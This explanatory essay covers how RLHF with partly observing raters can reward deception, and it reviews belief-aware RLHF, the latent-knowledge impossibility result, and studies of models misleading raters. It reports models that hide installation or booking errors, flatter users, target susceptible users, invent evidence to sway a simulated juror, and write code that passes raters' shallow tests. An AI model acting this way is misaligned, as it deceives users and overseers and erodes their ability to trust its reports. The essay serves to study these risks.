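In the NumPy task, the log that mentions only Python again gives the learner one equation for two unknowns, the values of a quiet success and of stopping. But the learner can find the value of stopping from other ratings. If the assistant tries to install NumPy without Python, it fails visibly, and the rater prefers an assistant that did nothing. The difference between these two outcomes shows that a visible failure lowers the value by 1. The rater also judges failed attempts that came after a successful Python installation. Adding 1 to the value of such an attempt gives the value of installing Python and stopping, which is 0 on the scale used earlier.

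The only remaining unknown is the value of a quiet success. A rater who gives a quiet success a probability of 0.9 sees an apparent value of 4.5 in the short log, so a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5. A rater who gives it a probability of 0.1 sees an apparent value of 0.5, and 0.5 / 0.1 is also 5. A learner given the raters' beliefs would therefore infer the same correct values from both, whereas ordinary RLHF would learn a different bad policy from each.

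Lang and colleagues describe other cases in which the inference works. In one, two hidden events look the same to the rater but cause delays of different lengths before the rater next sees something informative. The inference can also work when there is random noise in what the rater sees. Suppose each of two outputs produces its own signal two times in three and the other's signal the rest of the time, and the rater knows this and initially thinks the outputs equally likely. If one output is worth 3 more than the other, the rater will value its signal only 1 more than the other signal. A learner that knows how the noise works can multiply this difference by three to recover the true one, even if it does not know which signal the rater saw each time.

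### A task where it remains

A CUDA success is worth 11 and leaves the same log whether or not errors were suppressed, so the ratings determine only the average of the two values, weighted by the rater's beliefs. Each kind of success occurs in only one sequence of events, so no other rating helps to separate the two values.

If the rater thinks the assistant suppressed errors in 10% of successful installations, then values of 10 for a normal success and 20 for one with errors suppressed fit the ratings just as well. If a visible failure is worth −4, a hidden one is worth −5, and installations work half the time, the learner would assign 3 to a normal attempt and 7.5 to an attempt with errors suppressed. It would teach the assistant to hide errors even though its model of the rater is perfect.

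### Testing belief-aware RLHF

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic raters in both tasks. Their method, which we can call belief-aware RLHF, changes how developers fit the reward model. Ordinary fitting compares the scores of the two sequences that actually occurred, whereas belief-aware fitting takes, for each one, the average score over every sequence the rater thinks might have occurred, and compares the averages.

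| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about an ambiguous log | Ordinary RLHF learns to | Belief-aware RLHF learns to | Best policy found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install, errors hidden | Install, errors hidden | By neither |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install, errors shown | Stop after the drivers | By belief-aware only |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop after Python | Install quietly | By belief-aware only |
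| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Install with a verbose log | Install quietly | By belief-aware only |

Belief-aware RLHF found the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first case to the ambiguity that remains in the CUDA task. The second case had the same ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck. The theorem therefore gives us reason to expect only the two NumPy results. The learner was also given the synthetic raters' beliefs, and no developer has that information about real people.

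Correctly modelling the rater's beliefs can even lead to a worse policy. Suppose two outputs look identical to the rater and are each worth 1, while a third is recognisable and worth 2. Ordinary RLHF correctly favours the third, because every apparent value happens to equal the true value. If the rater thinks the two identical-looking outputs are equally likely, a learner that models this belief can infer only that their average value is 1. It could assign 5 to the first and −3 to the second, and train the policy to produce the first. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learners that choose cautiously among the values that fit the feedback, but they do not provide one.

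Developers could also rule out some candidates by assumption. With the three reports, they might assume that a concealed failure is worth no more than a program with one disclosed limitation, so B is worth at most 2. The equation above then implies that C is worth at least 2.78. An honest attempt that produces C nine times in ten and A otherwise is therefore worth at least 2.7, which is more than delivering A or B every time. The learner would choose the honest attempt without knowing the exact value of either clean report. But the assumption comes from the developers, not the ratings, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect. Replacing the Boltzmann formula with any other rule for the rater's choices would not make ordinary RLHF teach the honest attempt.

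### When the assumed belief is slightly wrong

Developers would at best know a rater's beliefs approximately. If there is no ambiguity and the error in the belief table is small enough, Lang and colleagues prove that

size of the error in the inferred values ≤ ρ · (size of the true values) · Q.

ρ is an upper bound on the error in the belief table, and Q depends on the rater's true beliefs and the task's structure. As ρ shrinks towards zero, so does the error in the values, and the learned policy comes close to the best one.

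A small error in the learner's model of the rater's beliefs can cause a large error in the values it infers. In the NumPy task, suppose the rater gives a quiet success a probability of 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.95. The learner will infer that a quiet success is worth 0.9 × 5 / 0.95, or about 4.7, instead of 5, and will still choose the right policy. If the rater's probability is 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.15, it will infer a value of 3.3. Installing quietly will then seem to be worth 1.2 on average, compared with 1.5 for installing with a verbose log, so the learner will go back to verbose logging. The learner's assumption is off by five percentage points in both cases, but the error does more damage in the second because the rater thinks a quiet success is unlikely, so the value they place on it has little effect on their ratings.

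### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré replace the table of whole sequences with the rater's beliefs about *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. Each output has a list of actual feature strengths and a list of the strengths that the rater believes it has. The rater likes or dislikes each feature by a certain weight, so

true value = sum of (weight × actual strength)

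apparent value = sum of (weight × believed strength).

The learner has both lists and must find the weights. Lang and Forré mostly assume that the rater reports apparent value as a number, which keeps the mathematics simple, but they also cover the case where the rater chooses between outputs.

The approach can work with very little data. In one example, a child rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her four ratings are enough to calculate how much she likes each feature, and so how much she would like any other story.

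Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. This is the case if the learner can build the actual features of every possible output by adding and subtracting the feature lists that the rater believes are correct when rating. The rater can be wrong about individual outputs.

In their coding example, a rater judges several blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Suppose, with invented weights, that validity is worth 3 to the rater and a vulnerability is worth −8. The rater gives the vulnerable block a 3. If they notice no vulnerability in any other block, the −8 never affects a rating. The learner could just as well conclude that the rater likes vulnerabilities, and reward code that contains them.

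The rater then sees another valid block, notices its vulnerability, and rates it −5. The learner knows that the rater noticed this vulnerability but missed the one in the first block, so it can infer from the ratings of −5 and 3 that the rater deducts 8 points for a vulnerability they notice. It can then correct the first rating to −5 as well, even though the rater still thinks that block is safe.

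Prior knowledge about the rater's values can also remove ambiguity. In another example, a hand moves around a grid of four squares and should press a button, but the rater sees the grid only from below. A learner that can assign any reward to any press might reward a press in one position and penalise it in the mirror-image position, which looks the same to the rater. If the learner is restricted to rewards that depend only on presses and not on the scene's orientation, the ratings determine the values completely.

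### Models that need not be exact

Developers do not have a list of the features a rater thinks in, either. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a substitute model would be good enough. A substitute *covers* the true belief model if, whatever values the true model allows, the substitute can reproduce both the true value of every output and the rater's apparent value for everything they see. It may use quite different features, such as ten kinds of vulnerability where the rater thinks only of "unsafe code".

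If the substitute covers the true model and is complete, any weights that reproduce the ratings will give the correct values, so the learner doesn't need to discover how the rater actually thinks. One way to guarantee covering is a linear translation that expresses each of the rater's features as a weighted sum of the substitute's. The same translation has to work for both what the outputs are really like and what the rater believes about them.

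The two requirements are in tension. Adding features makes it easier to cover the true model, but Lang and Forré prove that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. A substitute model with very many features might therefore fit the ratings without determining what the rater values. At the other extreme, a model with the single feature "goodness" always fits but is useless, because developers could specify it only if they already knew how good every output was.

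Lang and Forré propose building the substitute from *foundation models*, the large general-purpose networks behind systems such as chatbots. One adapted network would represent what an output is really like, and another would represent what the rater would believe about it. They are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, tools that translate a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. These translations are linear, as the theory requires.

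They call the proposal preliminary and did not test it. The hardest part may be modeling the rater's mistakes, since a network can represent a program accurately without representing how a hurried reader would misunderstand it. Developers would also have to rely on the first network for facts that the raters could not check.

### What an unaware rater leaves out

The coding example worked because the rater knew what a vulnerability was and had only overlooked one. A rater who has never heard of vulnerabilities would give the feature a believed strength of 0 in every block they could be shown, so the feature would not affect their ratings. A learner with an exact model of this rater's beliefs would know that the feature was missing but not what weight to give it. The weight still matters because the code's true value depends on it.

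The same thing happens with beliefs about whole sequences. Let p be the rater's probability that a clean report hides a failure. If p is exactly 0, the value of report B drops out of the learner's equation, so any value would satisfy it.

How an unaware rater with p = 0.01 values a hidden failure affects their choices only very slightly. With β = 1, this rater picks A over a clean report 27.5% of the time. If a hidden failure were worth −3 to them instead of 0, the share would be 28.1%. A learner would need many ratings to detect the difference, and a tiny error about p would obscure it. Even if the learner knew that C is worth 3, assuming p = 0.02 instead of 0.01 would lead it to infer that B is worth 1.5 instead of 0.

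Measuring p is also awkward, because asking a rater who had never thought of hidden failures may change p. The learner needs the belief the rater held when giving the ratings.

### Asking the AI system

The AI system often has information that the rater lacks. For example, an assistant that suppresses an error message has access to evidence that the installation failed. Lang and colleagues note that raters who could question the system about such things would be more like a rater who sees everything. This would work only if the system answered honestly. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) to the problem of training a system to report what it knows. "Latent" knowledge here means knowledge of facts that the person asking cannot observe.

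*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. It calls an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the system considers most probable. A football referee who believes and repeats a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. The paper proves that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, which suggests that developers could train for honesty by rewarding true answers.

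In practice, developers can reward only the answers that a rater judges to be true, so a system could learn to give whatever answer it predicts the rater will accept. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an *evaluation simulator*. If asked whether the installation worked, an honest assistant and an evaluation simulator would give the same answer for report C. For report B, the honest assistant would say the installation failed, while the evaluation simulator would say it worked.

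### Raters whose errors are learnable

Friedl and colleagues first consider a rater who makes mistakes during training. A mistake is *learnable* if the system's best guess about the rater's verdict, given what it can observe, differs from its best guess about the truth. If a rater clicks the wrong button at random one time in ten, the mistakes are not learnable, because the truth is still the best prediction of the verdict.

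Friedl and colleagues call a system *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation considered. They prove that when there are learnable mistakes, every such system is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The reward depends on matching the rater's verdict, so a system that earns the maximum must give the verdict it predicts the rater will give, even when it has better evidence that the verdict is wrong.

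The theorem holds even if the rater knows that some clean reports hide failures. A rater who correctly believes that one clean report in five hides a failure will still judge "it worked" to be the more likely answer for each clean report. An assistant that has read the log can predict this, so it can learn the rater's mistakes about report B. The rater could avoid these mistakes only by declining to judge clean reports.

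The word "every" makes this a strong result, but it applies only to systems that maximise reward perfectly. If raters make learnable mistakes on 1% of the questions, an honest system with complete information still gets 99% of the reward that an evaluation simulator gets. Real training may not be precise enough to remove such a small difference. The incentive favours dishonesty, but the theorem does not establish how strongly an imperfect system would follow it.

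### The impossibility theorem

The main theorem is about a rater who makes no mistakes in training. It has four premises:

1. The system earns its reward by giving the answer that matches the rater's best judgement.
2. The rater judges correctly in every situation that the developers use for training.
3. In at least one other situation, the rater would judge incorrectly.
4. The training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable systems. As far as the developers know, it could produce any system that earns the maximum reward in training.

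The method may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. In training, the truth and the rater's verdict always match, so both systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only in the situations described by the third premise, where the developers have given no feedback. An indifferent method does not favour the honest system, so the developers cannot rule out the simulator.

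The first premise reflects the fact that developers cannot base rewards on what they cannot observe. The second favours the developers. The third is hard to avoid, since it fails only for a rater who would be right about everything the system might ever be asked. Friedl and colleagues also favour the developers by assuming, for simplicity, that people and the AI system divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. A system with very different concepts might have no honest answer to give.

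This leaves the fourth premise, which does most of the work.

### Certainty and behaviour

Friedl and colleagues conclude in their abstract that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour can produce an honest system "with certainty". The theorem does not give a probability, and it would hold whether training produced evaluation simulators 99% of the time or once in a million.

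The argument also applies beyond honesty. Friedl and colleagues derive it from a general lemma about any two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. By similar reasoning, no set of arithmetic exercises could guarantee that a system has learned addition, because some other rule would give the same answers on those exercises and different answers on larger numbers. Yet systems often learn the intended rule. The theorem shows that an indifferent method cannot guarantee an honest system, but it is not evidence that honest systems are unlikely.

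The phrase about behaviour is also broader than the theorem. A training method may use only the system's answers and still favour one kind of solution, such as the simplest. Ordinary training might favour honesty if reporting what happened is simpler than working out what a rater would believe about it. The opposite is also plausible for language models, which learn from text that people wrote and so may be good at predicting what people will accept. A preference that the developers don't know about would not satisfy a cautious developer, because Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know. But evidence that training reliably favours honest systems would remove the fourth premise.

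Looking inside the system could remove it too, since two systems that give identical answers in training may compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues hope researchers will use interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to give feedback during training. They caution that AI systems may not have beliefs that anyone can read off. Developers would also have to test such a method on questions whose answers they know, then rely on it where they don't know the answer.

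The two theorems give developers a reason to leave out of training the questions that their raters cannot judge. Including these questions rewards a capable system for simulating the rater, whereas if they are left out, honesty is rewarded just as much as simulation. But somebody has to decide which questions to leave out. A rater who is unsure about a clean report can set it aside, but a rater who doesn't realize they cannot judge it will approve it, and the mistake will stay in the training data.

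## Evidence from human raters and users

If raters approve work they cannot judge, training a model on their approval should make it more convincing but not necessarily more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025, and other researchers have since challenged a large part of its evidence.

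### Two tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks on which they could check whether raters were right. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick an option and write an argument for it. The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

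The researchers trained the models, which were small at about 7 billion parameters, with three rewards. For the questions, they used a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments, and a general one that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they first watched how raters worked. Raters mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule agreed with raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as raters agreed with each other (0.63).

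The researchers then hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. These numbers exclude people dropped after a trial round for being careless, cheating or agreeing blindly with the model. Raters had three minutes for each question, with the passage on screen, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on tests of their own. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and never saw the same problem twice.

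### More approval, hardly any more correct work

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose in all of them.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
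| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which problems the model failed cannot explain the increase. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount. If correctness had not changed, nearly all the extra approvals would have gone to faulty programs.

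Error rates rose for most raters, so a few gullible ones did not cause the result. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, although the programming result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Reduced effort did not cause it either, since raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs produced after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540).

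As a control, the researchers trained models with a reward for being correct. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. Since the control also used reinforcement learning, this suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem.

Raters' comments indicate that before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the model's made-up evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had invented. Faulty programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

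### How sure were the raters?

Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. After the model was trained with RLHF, raters more often approved its wrong answers to questions, and did so with 100% confidence. For faulty programs, approvals increased mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers who rated them knew the problems were hard and were reluctant to call any program free of bugs.

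These figures are weak evidence of what raters believed. The researchers wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure", and they warn that the payment scheme makes the confidence ratings unreliable as probabilities. In programming, a verdict given with full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while one given with 75% confidence paid $4 or $2. "Unsure" always paid $2. A rater with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure".

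The experiment shows that raters were often wrong, but without reliable confidence ratings it cannot tell us how many were unaware.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. The raters could see the passage, but the reward models scored each argument from only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could not check a quotation or a claim about the story.

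The policy also received little of the story, because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question. It classified 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages as insufficient. GPT-4o makes mistakes, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full passage.

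A policy in this position can usually only guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, though that letter was sometimes A and sometimes B. Its accuracy fell slightly while its score from the reward model rose. The policy could raise its score by arguing better for whichever option it picked, but it could seldom do so by finding the right one.

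They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, because the stories were too long for Llama 2. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish verified quotations from unverified ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, which is chance level.

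In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the fall in the original experiment must have depended partly on the older model or its instructions. The researchers did not test the new model and the new instructions separately.

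The re-examination also covered only one of the three setups, the questions with the general reward. It included no human raters, so we do not know whether the improved model's remaining mistakes were more convincing than before. If the false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2% while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, wrong answers that raters approved would fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%. The model would be more useful overall, but raters would be worse at spotting its mistakes.

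### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the re-examination posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They wrote that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real raters with too little time to check a long article for every answer. They added that many companies also shorten texts to save computing power. By their account, they never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and they still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended.

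Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper by Wen and colleagues presented its method as standard RLHF. They also say the paper never mentions that the reward models did not see the story. This is not quite right, because an appendix table lists what the reward models received and the story is not on it, but a reader could easily miss the significance. Chandna and colleagues' stronger objection is that the judges in the earlier experiments the paper cited, who did not see the whole story either, had help that the reward models lacked, such as a tool that verified quotations or a debate between two models.

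Because the story was missing, whether through a bug or by design, the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF when the policy and the reward model both have the facts they need. The re-examination suggests that training can improve accuracy considerably when they do.

### What survives

The question-answering experiment still tests a grader that cannot see the facts. Without the story, a reward model may be unable to tell a genuine quotation from a well-made fake, just as a rater without the log cannot tell report B from report C. The theory of partially observing raters predicts that training will then favour convincing arguments whether or not they are true, and the results fit that prediction.

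The experiment also adds to the theory by showing that arguments that fooled a reward model without the story went on to fool people who had it. Those people had only three minutes, and few could read the passage's 5,000 tokens in that time, so much of it was effectively hidden from them too. The re-examination did not repeat the human study, so it does not contradict this result.

But this policy usually had too little information to know the truth, unlike an assistant that suppresses an error message, so it was bluffing more than concealing. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a model that knows the truth would learn to hide it.

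The programming result is less affected. Raters could see the whole program, and the training reward imitated how they checked programs. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. They did not rerun this experiment, and they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. The programming result remains the better evidence that training on how raters check work can teach a model to get past those checks, although it comes from ten raters and a reward the researchers wrote by hand.

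Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to insert vulnerabilities, but theirs did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. This result is a reason for caution about replacing raters' judgements with interpretability methods. It does not show that such methods must fail, because the model may not represent internally that its programs are wrong, in which case a probe would have nothing to detect.

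### Raters who defend choices they did not make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that asking raters to explain their verdicts, as Wen and colleagues did, often does not make them notice their mistakes. Fifty paid raters compared pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one. Four times for each rater, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify choosing it.

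Raters failed to report 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters reported none of the four they saw. One rater had picked a reply explaining that the name "morning star" for Lucifer may come from the planet Venus. After the swap, the same rater praised the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate. Raters' explanations after unreported swaps were about as long as the explanations of their real choices and took about as much time to write.

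Some raters may have noticed the swaps without saying so, since nine people who had reported none described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the choices may also have been close, and a person who barely preferred one reply could forget which it was. The experiment doesn't test whether people can recognise good work, only whether they recognise their own choices, and nobody swaps replies in ordinary training. It does show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a rater had a firm reason for a rating.

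### Paid raters and users

Developers also train models on feedback from the people who use their products, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down on a chatbot's reply. Developers can screen paid raters, give them instructions, audit their work and show them more evidence, whereas users rate their own conversations when they want to and by their own standards.

Users have some advantages over paid raters because they know what they wanted and may eventually learn whether the advice worked. But they usually give feedback before they find out. They also have a personal stake in the reply, so they have more reason than a paid rater to enjoy being told that their business plan is brilliant or that they were right in an argument with their sister.

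In an experiment with simulated users, Williams and Carroll (2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*) found that a model could also learn to manipulate the susceptible ones and behave well with everyone else. Chandna and colleagues, who include Carroll, accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows much about how strong the effect is with paid raters.

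The distinction between raters and users is not always clear. Chatbot Arena's voters are unpaid members of the public, but they compare replies side by side, as paid raters often do. Wen and colleagues' general reward model was trained on such votes, so even that part of their experiment did not start from paid raters' judgements.

User feedback can mislead a learner even when users have not mistaken a bad answer for a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions. People tended to give these at the end of a conversation, so the reward model associated them with goodbyes. The share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye at every turn.

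### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and then withdrew the update because it flattered and agreed with people too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

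The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

User approval misled OpenAI again when it was deciding whether to release the model. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

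This is better evidence than a laboratory study in one respect, because it concerns a real product with hundreds of millions of users, but it is weaker evidence of cause. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. Other parts of the update, such as fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations, may have contributed. The case also does not directly compare users with paid raters, since OpenAI did not explain how much of its main reward signal came from human ratings.

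We also cannot tell from thumbs-up ratings why people liked the replies. A user who likes a flattering assessment of their business plan may believe it, and so overestimate the reply much as an unaware rater overestimates report B. Or they may know it is flattery and enjoy it anyway, without being mistaken about the facts. Developers might want to discourage flattery in both cases, but only the user who believed it would change their rating on learning the truth.

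### Approval from people who have been misled

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of mistake in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used an automated system to find signs that the chatbot might distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

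In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received more thumbs-up ratings than usual. When there were signs that the harm had actually occurred, conversations in which the chatbot had distorted people's actions or value judgements got lower ratings than usual. People who regretted sending messages it had written, for example, could say so. But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations above average, and most gave no sign of realising that anything was wrong.

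These are correlations, and they come only from people who left a rating. Sharma and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings to see what it would learn. Signs of actual harm were also very rare, and an automated system can misjudge a conversation when it has no other evidence about the person's life.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people eventually discover that the chatbot's advice was bad, but someone who still believes a conspiracy theory that the chatbot confirmed may be just as satisfied a year later.

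## Evidence from simulated users and automated judges

Researchers can instruct a language model to play a gambling addict and train a chatbot on its approval to see what the chatbot learns, an experiment that would be unethical with real addicts. They can also use a language model as an automated judge that grades the answers. In both cases, they can control what the rater sees, for example by hiding a failed booking, or change twelve of its verdicts and repeat the training with everything else the same. They get far more ratings, too: Wen and colleagues' human study had 45 raters, while an automated judge can grade 30,000 answers in a single training run.

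### How well a language model stands in for a person

Simulated users do not behave much like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers of an airline or a shop, using the same 165 tasks. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative and tended to change course quietly after the assistant made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. The simulated customers also gave higher ratings. Developers cannot correct for this by subtracting a constant, because *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that, compared with real users, simulated users make assistants look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately hard ones.

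Ignorance is especially hard to simulate. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told language models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11, who "may not always answer correctly". The models got 96–98% of the questions right, while real pupils got 69%. Limiting how much of the text a model could use to answer brought its scores closer to the pupils'.

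*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found a similar problem in 1,777 chatbot conversations. When the chatbot endorsed a user's claim that an automated judge considered false, 12% of real users objected in their next message. A simulator built on a GPT-6 model objected 58% of the time, although it was supposed to play the person who had made the claim. On a smaller sample, instructing the simulator to use only what the user had shown they knew reduced the rate from 57% to 41%. Other simulators reacted more like real users when contradicted, but some of them also objected far too often.

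A simulated user is a poor model of someone who holds a false belief, unless the researchers withhold the facts that would correct that belief.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams and Carroll withheld such a fact in one of their experiments. A user asks a chatbot to book something, such as a flight or hotel. The booking tool returns an error, but the user sees only the chatbot's messages. If the chatbot claims success, the user is in the same position as a rater reading report B.

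The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved well in nearly all of their tests. A second copy of the model played most of the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the cycle with new conversations. Within a few rounds the chatbot was hiding errors. Sometimes it told users that a failed booking had gone through, a clear case of deceptive inflation. Other times it asked whether they really wanted to travel, or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

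In another experiment, users described a temptation such as gambling or theft, and only some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Background notes described these users as easily led and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were easily led, the chatbot learned to encourage them and kept giving everyone else sensible advice.

The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one variant, half of the users were susceptible and the only clue was their favourite colour, red or blue. The chatbot learned to exploit this clue even faster than an explicit mention of gullibility, perhaps because it is more careful with users described as gullible. In another variant, the starting information was the same for everyone, so the chatbot had to infer from the conversation which users were susceptible. It behaved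 harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

These susceptible users rewarded different things from the other users, but may have known just as much. The experiment is still relevant to unaware raters, because a model that can identify which raters miss a certain kind of fault could target them in the same way. Williams and Carroll point out that paid raters are harder to target, since the model usually has no information about them.

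Two remedies were disappointing. Mixing in standard safety data, even at up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on publicly available safety tests. The researchers also had an automated judge remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this judge could see the error and had been instructed that hiding an error was deception. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, which the judge often failed to catch.

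The booking tool failed every time, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice, so the experiment cannot measure how often this would happen with real users. It does show that if a small group of users rewards harmful replies, a model can learn to identify that group through ordinary training, without being instructed to.

### A juror who believes the evidence

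In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models directly for changing a simulated juror's mind. They used records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model being trained played the prosecutor and argued from a fixed list of evidence over three rounds. The juror was a larger language model that reported the probability of the defendant's guilt after each round. The reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The starting probability was 0.5 for a neutral juror and 0.1 for a stubborn one.

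The juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". By design, then, the juror could allow for omissions but had no reason to suspect that the prosecutor would invent evidence.

Before training, the smaller of the two main models, with 4 billion parameters, raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by an average of 0.49. After 100 training steps, the increase was 0.86, which took the juror from 0.1 to near certainty. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, even though the prosecutor was instructed to be honest. In one case, the model cited surveillance video from a public house, although none of the trials in the set took place after 1913. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. After training, both models also fabricated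 more in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

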